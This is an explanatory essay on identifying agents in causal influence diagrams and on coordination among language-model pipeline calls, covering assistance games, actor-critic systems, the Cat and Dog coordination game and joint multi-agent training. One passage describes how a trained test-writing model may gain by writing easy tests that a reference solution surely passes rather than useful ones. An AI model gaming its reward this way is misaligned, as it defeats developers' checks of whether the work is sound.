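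A test's result can depend on how the other rules are fixed. At the babbling equilibrium, neither call can change the expected score on its own, so reversing the scoring gives neither a reason to change its rule. Someone who tested only there would wrongly conclude that the pipeline contained no decisions. The full procedure avoids this error by trying every setting of the other rules.

If each call receives its own copy of the score, the experimenter can learn more by changing only one copy. Suppose the second call always copies the message, and the experimenter changes its copy of the score to 2 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. The first call's copy is still 1 for a match. If the first call responds only to its own copy, it keeps copying the bit. If one owner adds up both copies, the first call switches to inverting the bit, because the total is 2 for a mismatch and 1 for a match.

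This works because the calls no longer have a common payoff. It requires two signals that can be changed separately, so it can't be done when a single number updates both calls. Drawing that number as two utility nodes wouldn't help, and Kenton and colleagues advise against including variables that can't vary independently.

### Wrong mergers and wrong splits

In an assistance game, which the previous section called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot has to infer the payoff it shares with a human from the human's actions. In the version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the human and the robot each act twice. All four decision rules respond to the shared payoff, so the procedure assigns all four decisions to one agent.

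Kenton and colleagues recognise this as an error and identify the assumption that fails. Their proof requires every connected group of decisions and utilities to belong to a single agent (their Assumption 1), but here one group contains two agents. Kenton and colleagues consider their other assumptions more benign.

In another of their examples, the same pattern gives the right answer. An AI system makes two decisions, and a human may override either of them. Both decision rules respond to the same payoff, and here both decisions do belong to one agent, the AI system. So the terminal arrows alone can't distinguish one agent acting repeatedly from a human and a robot with a common goal. A safety analyst who accepted the merged diagram of the assistance game would attribute the human's choices to the system under analysis.

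The procedure can also split one agent in two. Suppose a model translates documents in the morning and forecasts electricity demand in the afternoon, with a separate score for each task. Neither task affects the other's score, so no terminal arrows connect them, and the procedure finds two agents. Kenton and colleagues accept this because they think no experiment could show whether one agent or two had made such independent decisions.

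This mistake is usually harmless. The total payoff is the sum of two parts that depend on different rules, so the best rules and the equilibria are the same for one owner as for two. The mistake matters when the tasks compete, for example for limited computing time. A single owner would use less of it on translation if accurate forecasts became more valuable, while a separate owner of the translation task would not. An experimenter who suspects that two tasks have a common owner can therefore make them compete and check whether raising the value of one reduces the computing time used on the other.

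The procedure misses some agents. Suppose Red's action affects only Blue's payoff, and Blue's action affects Red's. Red can benefit only by adopting a rule that leads Blue to behave differently. The procedure holds Blue's rule fixed while testing Red's, so it finds no response and labels Red's action a chance event. It could also miss a pipeline component that benefits only by changing its reviewer's habits.

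The method also doesn't fit cases where variables share a rule, because it gives each variable its own rule node. Fox and colleagues note that the standard definition of sufficient recall also assumes a separate rule for each variable.

In the pipeline version of the absent-minded driver, testing each call separately can mislead. Suppose an experimenter replaces the first call with a script that always continues, then retrains the model. The model's rule now governs only the second call, so the model learns to stop there. If a script that always stops replaces the second call instead, the model learns to continue at the first. Together these results suggest a pipeline that can earn 4, but the real one can't earn more than 4/3 on average because it must use the same rule for both calls, a constraint that each test removes.

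### An actor and a critic

Many reinforcement-learning systems consist of an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the reward from each action. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. In the model that Kenton and colleagues use, the actor's payoff is the reward the critic predicts for the chosen action, and the critic's payoff is minus the squared error of that prediction. The actor and critic do not share a payoff, so they are not a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, and the procedure correctly finds two agents.

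According to Kenton and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned the reliability of incentive analysis because this system can also plausibly be drawn with the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary mechanism. In that diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its payoff, so the usual criterion finds no instrumental control incentive on either. Yet the system as a whole acts to influence both.

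Adding the missing agent corrects the diagram but doesn't recover the incentive to influence the state. The critic's objective is to predict accurately and the actor's is to get a high prediction, so neither has a reason of its own to influence the state. The incentive appears in a coarser diagram that contains only the action, the state and the reward, with one agent that maximises reward.

Kenton and colleagues said that this coarser diagram was also accurate, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves it. In that paper, a coarser model is valid if it gives the same outcomes as the detailed one, both with the rules unchanged and after any of a specified set of changes to them.

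For example, suppose action 0 leads to the good state with probability 0.2 and action 1 with probability 0.8. The good state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts 0.26 for action 0 and 0.74 for action 1, so the actor picks action 1. If the experimenter swaps the two actions' effects, the predictions swap and the actor picks action 0. An agent that maximised reward directly would make the same choice as the actor in both cases.

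This result requires a critic that predicts accurately for both actions, including the one the actor doesn't take. Jørgensen and colleagues build this into their model. But the critic's payoff depends only on its prediction for the chosen action. If it wrongly predicts a very low reward for the better action, the actor never takes that action, so the mistake never lowers the critic's payoff. Neither the actor nor the critic can gain by changing its policy alone, and the coarser diagram predicts the wrong action. The shipyard managers had the same problem with responses to situations that never arose.

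### How the choice of variables affects the answer

The actor and critic can be two agents or one, depending on which variables the diagram includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. With all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the diagram leaves out correctness instead, the blueprint is a decision and the thermometer is the utility.

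In comments on a forum post about the paper by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton wrote that he expected a coarser choice of variables to preserve whether a system contains any agency, but not how many agents it contains. Ryan Carey objected that the method isn't a full procedure for identifying agents, because someone must first decide what counts as a policy, for example, whether a spinal reflex is a policy or merely part of the body. Tom Everitt, a coauthor, replied that repeated play gives a natural way to separate rules from ordinary variables, and said the work's main value was conceptual.

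Later work hasn't removed this dependence. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, an account of agency published in 2026, also starts with an observer who marks out one part of a system as the agent and the rest as its environment. It then measures how each affects the other.

Still, some choices of variables give better predictions than others. Suppose we leave the message out of the message pipeline and draw a single agent that reads the bit and chooses the output. This diagram predicts that the output will always match the bit. That is correct if one owner chooses the best rules for both calls, but it can fail if the calls have separate owners, because they could be babbling. By the standard of Jørgensen and colleagues, the coarser diagram is valid for the single owner but not for the separate ones.

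Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how well a one-agent model fits when the match isn't exact. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, whose votes set each country's level of pollution. They then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, the one-agent model reduced the prediction error by 89 per cent when the median vote decided, but increased it by 9 per cent when a randomly chosen citizen decided. A third voting system, which uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile, gave a 95 per cent reduction, but this is less informative than the median-vote result because the one-agent model was exact by construction in that system.

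### Sufficient recall as a test of ownership

Kenton and colleagues suggest that future work might fix the error in the assistance game by using sufficient recall. An agent has sufficient recall if its own decision rules form no cycle in the mechanised graph. If assigning a group of decisions to one agent would create a cycle, the procedure would divide them among several agents.

If one agent owned both calls in the message pipeline, it would lack sufficient recall, so the result of this test would always be two agents. That result is correct if two companies own the calls. But the test makes the one-agent model wrong by definition, no matter who chose the rules.

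Milch and Koller (2008) give an example of the drawback in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*. A film star wants to avoid a robot that is trying to eat at the same restaurant. A week later he has forgotten his choice and must choose again, and he gains a little if both choices are the same. He knows which of the two restaurants sponsored the winning youth baseball team, but the robot doesn't.

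Suppose that avoiding the robot on the first night is worth 1 to him and being consistent is worth 0.4. If he and the robot choose at random each time, he averages 0.7. If he goes to the sponsor's restaurant both times, the robot still can't predict where he will be, and his average rises to 0.9. If he uses the sponsorship for only one of the choices, his average stays at 0.7.

The star's two rules depend on each other, so the proposed test would divide him into two people. Both choosing at random would then be an equilibrium, since neither could gain by changing alone. An analyst who relied on the test would treat this as stable, although the actual star has a good reason to abandon it. Milch and Koller introduced sufficient recall to rule out such cases when simplifying a diagram, not to decide which agent owns which decision.

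Artificial agents may forget on purpose. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes how a player could use several instances of a language model to hold private information and then commit to forgetting it. This could help a buyer who can't judge information without seeing it, but has no reason to pay for it afterwards. One instance could inspect the information and tell the buyer only whether to purchase it. This arrangement has the same structure as the message pipeline, so a test based on sufficient recall would count the single buyer as two agents.

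The test can also fail in the other direction. Adding an arrow that gives the second call in the pipeline the bit as input removes the cycle without changing who owns that call. The test would then allow one agent to own both calls, even if two companies had built them.

Sufficient recall also doesn't always single out one way of dividing the decisions, because giving every decision its own agent always satisfies it. Requiring as few agents as possible narrows the choice, but if a pipeline has two calls in a cycle and a third outside it, the third could still share an agent with either of the other two.

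### Making only a joint change pay

The one-agent and team models differ in which changes of plan an equilibrium has to withstand. This suggests another experiment, in which the experimenter changes the payoffs so that the system can gain only by changing several rules together, then checks whether it makes those changes. None of the work on agent discovery described here proposes this as a test of ownership.

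Suppose two calls each output 0 or 1. At first the pipeline earns 1 if both output 0 and nothing otherwise, and the experimenter waits until both reliably output 0. The experimenter then adds a payoff of 2 for both outputting 1. If only one call switches to 1, the payoff falls to nothing, but if both switch, it doubles. An owner that chooses both rules should therefore switch both, while two calls that each treat the other's rule as fixed should keep outputting 0.

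Jørgensen and colleagues use the same payoffs to show that two agents with a shared payoff need not count as one agent. The pair can settle on the equilibrium worth 1, but a single agent making both decisions would move away from it, so the one-agent model is not a valid summary of the pair.

The experiment needs a control, because a system that stays at 0 may not have learned about the new payoff. The experimenter can check by adding a different payoff that requires only one call to change. If the system doesn't respond to that payoff either, its failure to make the joint change is not evidence about ownership.

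Random exploration can also produce a misleading switch. If one call tries 1 with probability e, the other earns 2e on average from outputting 1 and 1 − e from outputting 0. Once e exceeds 1/3, the other call gains by switching alone. Lowering the new payoff from 2 to 1.1 raises this threshold to about 0.48, which makes a misleading switch less likely.

With more than two calls, the experimenter can test each pair separately. If calls A and B switch rules together when only a joint switch raises the payoff, but B and C don't in the same kind of test, this suggests that something coordinates A with B but not B with C. Pairwise tests may still miss an ability to change three or more rules at once, so larger groups need their own tests.

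A system that passes the control but doesn't make the joint change probably has no owner choosing its rules together, though a system with a single owner can also fail to make the change. The owner might reconsider one decision at a time, or a developer might train both calls in small steps when the first steps toward the joint change lower the score. In either case, the team model's equilibria better predict what the system will do, even if one company owns everything.

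Making the joint change is weaker evidence, because a well-coordinated team would make it too. The teammates might talk beforehand, follow a common planner or use team reasoning. Jørgensen and colleagues find that their two agents would count as one if each chose its action assuming that the other would then make its best reply. Each would see that outputting 1 leads to the payoff of 2.

As long as the payoff is common and each call has its own rule, a forgetful agent and a team have the same best plans, so no choice of payoffs can distinguish them. The experiment can show that something coordinates the calls, which may be all a developer needs to predict the score, but not whether a reviewer that cooperates with a writer is an independent party or part of the same agent.

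Statistical tests of the outputs have the same limitation. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether a group of language-model agents is more than a collection of individuals by looking for information about the group's future behaviour that is present only in the combination of its members' outputs. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), each group had ten agents, whose guesses had to add up to a hidden number. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Giving them different personas made their behaviour differ in stable ways, and telling them to think about the other agents made the group's behaviour more stable. This is evidence of coordination, but a single owner running all ten agents by the same rules would produce the same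 data.

An experimenter can at least narrow down how the coordination works, for example by blocking all communication between the calls and then changing the payoffs so that two joint changes are equally good. Suppose each call can now also output 2, and the pipeline earns 2 if both output 1 or both output 2. Separate calls that use team reasoning but break the tie at random will match only half the time. If the calls match every time, a common owner or an earlier agreement may have settled the choice for both, but two copies of the same model might also match because they break ties in the same way.

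## What is known of language-model pipelines

A developer can usually work out which agents to assign a pipeline's decisions to from its code and training records. These show what information each call receives, where its rule came from and what the training rewarded. Changing the payoffs and retraining the pipeline is another way to find out, but it is more expensive. The table lists questions, based on the differences between the one-agent and team models, that the developer can answer using the code and records.

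| Question | Answer | Model that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Is the payoff truly common? | No | Neither; use a game between agents with different payoffs |
| Do the calls share weights and a prompt? | Yes, and their inputs look alike | One shared decision rule, under either model |
| | They share weights but have different prompts | Separate rules, under either model |
| Does each call know its position? | It sees everything that earlier calls saw and did | One agent with perfect recall |
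| | It knows its role but not what earlier calls saw | A forgetful agent or a team |
| | It can't tell whether it has already acted | An absent-minded agent |
| Where did the rules come from? | One developer chose or trained them together | The one-agent model, if the process can find good joint changes |
| | Separate developers tuned them | The team model |
| | Each call improvises at run time | Neither, without testing |
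| Do the calls share a random seed? | Yes | A mixed policy |
| | No | Behavioural policies |

A payoff can look common when it isn't, because the score a developer reports may differ from the reward that trained the components. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) train one model to write code and another to write tests for it. Both get a reward when the final program passes a trusted set of tests. The coder gets a further reward for its own code's pass rate, and the tester gets one when a correct reference solution passes its tests. The tester may therefore gain by writing simple tests that the reference is sure to pass, even if harder ones would help the coder more.

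Two roles can share the same weights and still follow different decision rules. In MATPO, a system described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a planner and an executor use the same model with different prompts.

In practice, language-model calls do lose track of their position in a pipeline. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024, updated September 2026) describes an analysis by Cemri and colleagues of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks for language-model teams. The frameworks failed in 41 to 86.7 per cent of cases. The causes included agents that repeated finished work, lost their interaction history or didn't recognise that the task was over. A modeller who assumes that every call can identify its position would miss such failures.

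The usual formal model treats random sampling as the use of behavioural policies. For example, in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026), each agent samples its response independently, given what it has seen and done so far.

In many language-model pipelines, the calls work out what to do as they run, and neither model predicts how well their improvised rules will work together.

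### A game with two good codes and a safe way out

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models that had to work together without joint training or earlier contact. Their main game, Cat and Dog, is the message pipeline with a safe alternative added. Alice sees an animal, which is a cat or a dog at random. Bob is behind a wall and can't see it. Alice has four options:

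- Turn on a light on Bob's side, at no cost.
- Leave the light off, at no cost.
- Remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, at a cost of 5.
- Stop the game, which earns 1.

If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, which earns 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. He can also stop, which earns 0.5. Both players receive the total.

The players earn 10 with either "light on means cat" or "light on means dog" if they share the convention. Removing the wall earns them −5 + 10 = 5 and requires no convention. A single agent making both decisions would pick either convention and earn 10. In the team model, removing the wall is also an equilibrium, provided Bob would stop if he saw only the light.

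Whether to signal depends on how well Alice's rule for using the light matches Bob's rule for guessing. Let a be how much more often Alice turns on the light for a cat than for a dog, and b how much more often Bob guesses "cat" with the light on than with it off. If Alice always uses the light and Bob always guesses, he is right with probability ½(1 + ab), as in the message pipeline, so the average payoff is 10ab. This beats removing the wall only if ab is above ½, that is, if Bob is right more than three-quarters of the time. Players who choose their conventions at random get an average payoff of 0.

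### One author for both rules, or two

Hayler and colleagues gave the models the full rules and asked them to aim for a high score with independently developed partners. In one version of the experiment, each model wrote a program containing a complete rule for Alice and another for Bob. The researchers then scored each program playing both roles, pairs of programs by the same model playing together, and pairs by different models playing together. The table gives the average scores.

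| Model | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

All three columns use the same game and payoffs. In the first column, one author chooses both rules, as the one-agent model assumes, and the score is close to the maximum of 10. In the other two, the rules have separate authors, and the average score is below the 5 that anyone can guarantee.

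The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model, so its individual figures are rough. Still, copies of the same model don't always agree. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each nearly always wrote programs compatible with their own copies' programs, while Claude Opus 4.5 mostly wrote incompatible ones.

The programs often searched for a natural code but arrived at different ones. Some put the animals and the light's states in order and matched the first of each, so that "on" meant cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so that "off" meant cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

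In a similar card game, the labels did lead the programs to a shared convention. The first player had to signal a 1 or a 2 by choosing A or C, and the programs converged on A for 1 and C for 2. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10, well above the safe payoff of 8.

In the other version of the experiment, the models played directly, with a separate call for each move. Gemini 3 Pro always used the light to mean cat, so it did well when paired with itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini acknowledged in its written reasoning that the choice was arbitrary, but used the light anyway to avoid paying 5. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that a light naturally meant dog.

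GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 over 100 games with itself and scored 0 or less in 9 per cent of them. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and scored 0 or less in 53 per cent. In a later round with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, pairs of different models averaged about 2.9. Each pairing played only five games, but the models would again have done better by always removing the wall.

### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

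If a model has a stable idea of the natural convention, it should be able to use that convention with a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues tested this by adding two sentences to the prompt telling the model that its partner was an identical instance in a different role.

The models did worse after learning that their partner was a copy. Playing Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75 per cent of trials. This fell to about 5 per cent, and in the other trials it turned on the light whichever animal it saw. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had removed the wall more than 95 per cent of the time when they saw a dog, and this fell to about half. When they played Bob, they also guessed more often instead of stopping.

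Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, so GPT-5.2 had switched from a safe plan to babbling. If Bob guesses whenever he sees only the light, he is right half the time and the average score in those games is 0. The expected score then falls from about 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 to 0.05 × 5 = 0.25.

Shared weights are not enough reason to treat copies of a model as one agent. The one-agent model assumes that something chooses Alice's and Bob's rules together. Identical weights ensure only that the same input produces the same output probabilities, and Alice and Bob have different inputs. Each call has to predict the other's convention, and being told that the other is a copy helps only if the model's answer is stable.

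Even Alice's own rule requires separate model calls to agree. If a call shown a cat uses the light to mean cat, and a call shown a dog uses it to mean dog, both turn it on. This would explain why GPT-5.2's light was always on, though Hayler and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. It would also explain why GPT-5.2 did so much better when it wrote programs, because a program has to state what Alice does for both animals.

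The earlier stage-by-stage analysis, which uses a separate player for each situation an agent can distinguish, fits such calls better than a team of two does. Before anyone removes the wall, Cat and Dog has four such players: Alice with a cat, Alice with a dog, Bob with the light on and Bob with the light off.

Identical calls to a model may return different outputs. Hayler and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which should make a model choose its most likely output every time, but they note that most frontier models still vary. Lowering the temperature therefore does not replace a common seed.

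A developer can also measure a and b, instead of guessing how well copies will coordinate, by calling the language model repeatedly with each animal and each state of the light. After GPT-5.2 learned about its copy, its signals gave a = 0, so no rule for Bob could have made them useful. Gemini 3 Pro's consistent code makes both numbers close to 1 in absolute value, so the one-agent model predicts quite well how it plays with itself in this game.

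None of these models had trained with its partner, and a game with two equally good codes is unusually hard when partners have to improvise. In a real pipeline, the words in a message would usually favor one code over the other. GPT-5.2's collapse is therefore good evidence that copies of a model can fail to act as one agent, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

Among newer models given the standard prompt, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at its lowest reasoning setting but did so 74 per cent of the time at its highest. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 26 to 49 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 11 per cent, far below the older GPT-5.2. These rates don't show how well each model would do with a copy, because a model that always used the same signalling code would earn 10 with it.

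### Agreeing on principles instead of a plan

A developer who controls both prompts can solve Cat and Dog by writing "light on means cat" in each. The developer then effectively owns both decisions, and the pair can earn 10. A person can also give a convention to agents that learn by trial and error. In instructRL, a method Amato describes, the person states the convention in ordinary language and a language model judges which actions fit it.

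Companies that build their agents separately may not know which tasks the agents will share, so they can't agree on a code for each one. Hayler and colleagues suggest agreeing instead on general principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Their handwritten version instructs a model to avoid any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention, by checking whether an equivalent signalling code could replace the planned one and whether the players could swap roles.

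With this text in every prompt, all pairings in the later round of Cat and Dog scored 5. Examples of good coordination in other games worked much less reliably. The principles also prevented failures by GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast when each played with itself.

Players who follow the principles give up the chance of earning 10, which is a mistake in some games. When players repeat a game like Cat and Dog for ten rounds, they can establish a code in the first round and use it in the rest. In this version, GPT-5.2 playing with itself averaged 82.7 without the principles. With them, it kept choosing the safe option and averaged 50. In the card game where alphabetical order had worked, the principles lowered the average for programs written by different models from 9.53 to 7.10.

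Principles against arbitrary roles cause a different problem when somebody has to go first. In another game, two players have to cross a fragile bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. With the principles, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast more often got stuck waiting for each other, and the failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent. The average score still improved, because the penalty for waiting is much smaller than the penalty for a collapse. Hayler and colleagues mention two Waymo cars that behaved similarly in a narrow passage, each trying to give way to the other.

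A language model also searched for better principles by proposing changes and keeping those that worked. The resulting one-sentence principle is to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations the partner might have, and to avoid actions that work only if the partner infers one unstated reason. Grok 4.1 Fast did better across the games with this principle than with the handwritten one, although the search had used only two of the games.

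Such principles change which equilibrium a modeller should expect without changing who owns the decisions. The players still choose separately, but they are more likely to choose a plan that works even if there is a misunderstanding.

### Training several models on one reward

Training the components together should make improvised conventions unnecessary. Researchers often describe such training as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, the agents may see only part of the world's state. Each agent receives its own observation and acts on its own history. Their combined actions determine the next state and a reward that all the agents share.

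This is the team model extended over many steps, with rules the agents have to learn. In the version by Chen and colleagues, an observation is a prompt and an action is a whole response. Each agent can use only as much of its own history as fits in its context window, so it can forget parts of a long conversation.

Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization (MAGRPO), a 2026 method by Liu and colleagues, trains language models in this setting. It runs the models together several times on the same task and compares each run's total reward with the average across runs. According to *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), every agent's update uses the same comparison. If a run does better than average, each model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in that run.

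Amato identifies this as an instance of an older method. Peshkin and colleagues proved in 2000 that if all the agents using this method update at the same time on the same runs, their separate updates add up to the update that a single owner of all the rules would make. In this sense training has one owner, even though the trained models later act separately. But training is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, where no small change to the rules raises the score.

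If the agents take turns learning a best response while the others stay fixed, the guarantee is weaker, because training can end at a poor Nash equilibrium such as babbling.

Simultaneous training can still get stuck in Cat and Dog. Suppose Alice removes the wall and Bob stops if he sees only the light, which earns 5. Now let Alice signal with probability s, and let Bob guess by the same code with probability g when he sees only the light. The average payoff is

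5(1 − s) + s[10g + 0.5(1 − g)] = 5 − 4.5s + 9.5sg.

Signalling lowers the payoff unless g is above 4.5/9.5 (about 0.47). No small change improves the plan, so a pair that starts with it can stay at a payoff of 5. A single owner comparing whole plans would see that a payoff of 10 is possible.

Conventional learning agents have got stuck in a similar way. In a game that Hayler and colleagues take from earlier work, Bob has a lever that releases either a trampoline or a tiger. Only Alice knows which it is, and she can tell Bob only by jumping. Jumping earns a reward if there is a trampoline and Bob pulls the lever, but it is also an equilibrium for Alice never to jump and Bob never to pull. Two standard training methods, MAPPO and QMIX, usually settled on that equilibrium, although both use information about the whole team during training. Several language models that wrote both players' rules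 found the best plan.

Shared randomness can help training find joint changes. If two agents each try something new in 5 per cent of runs, independently, both do so in only one run in 400. If they use a common random number to decide when to experiment, both do so in one run in 20. Amato describes a method called MAVEN that draws one random value at the start of each episode and lets every agent's choices depend on it.

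Training language models together has produced large gains on some tasks. Zhao and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to plan paths on a grid. One copy writes and runs code to find a path, and the other checks the result and chooses the moves. Working together, the copies solved 16 per cent of the problems after being trained separately and 96 per cent after being trained together.

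The second result is within four points of a perfect score, so training must have come close to the team optimum on this task. Swapping the two trained models' roles reduced the success rate to 6 per cent, which shows how specialised they had become. The drop needn't come from a private code, though, because each model was then in a role it hadn't been trained for.

Zhao and colleagues' training method also resembles a stage-by-stage test. At each turn, it samples four responses from one model in the same situation, compares their rewards, and continues from the best. This can find a better response to what has happened so far, but it doesn't directly compare plans that require several models to change.

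On harder tasks it's difficult to tell whether training has found the best joint plan. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the two-model system solved 24.0 per cent of the problems when each role had its own weights and 20.9 per cent when the roles shared them. The failures could come from poor coordination or from a small model's limited ability to program.

On OlympiadBench, a mathematics benchmark, the order reversed, and shared weights scored 39.6 per cent while separate weights scored 35.2 per cent. Separate weights can't lower the best attainable score, because the two roles could still have identical weights. The shared model must therefore have learned better, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that one role benefited from the other's training data.

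Training with a common reward can even make a team worse. When Zhao and colleagues applied a standard single-agent training method unchanged to the larger Qwen3-8B, its success rate on a set of competitive programming problems fell from 17.6 per cent without training to 10.3 per cent. The method compares responses as if they answered the same prompt, but after a few turns the conversations differ, and so do the prompts. Comparing only responses from the same agent at the same turn raised the rate to 18.1 per cent.

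*Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) reports a smaller gain on its own coding tasks. A team trained on a joint reward passed 74.6 per cent of tests, compared with 61.3 per cent for a single model. This comparison changes both the number of agents and the training, so it can't show how much the joint reward contributed. In a test on writing tasks that changed only the reward, replacing the joint reward with separate local ones lowered the quality score from 98.7 to 94.0 per cent and increased the average number of turns from 8.3 to 12.1.

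A higher score after joint training shows that the new plan is better than the old one, but not that it is the best. Cat and Dog would allow a more direct check because its best score is known. An experimenter could first train two models until Alice reliably removes the wall and Bob stops when he sees only the light, then continue training them together on the shared payoff. If their score stayed at 5, joint training would have found only a local optimum. If it reached 10, the experimenter could pair each model with a partner from another training run to see whether the new code still works.
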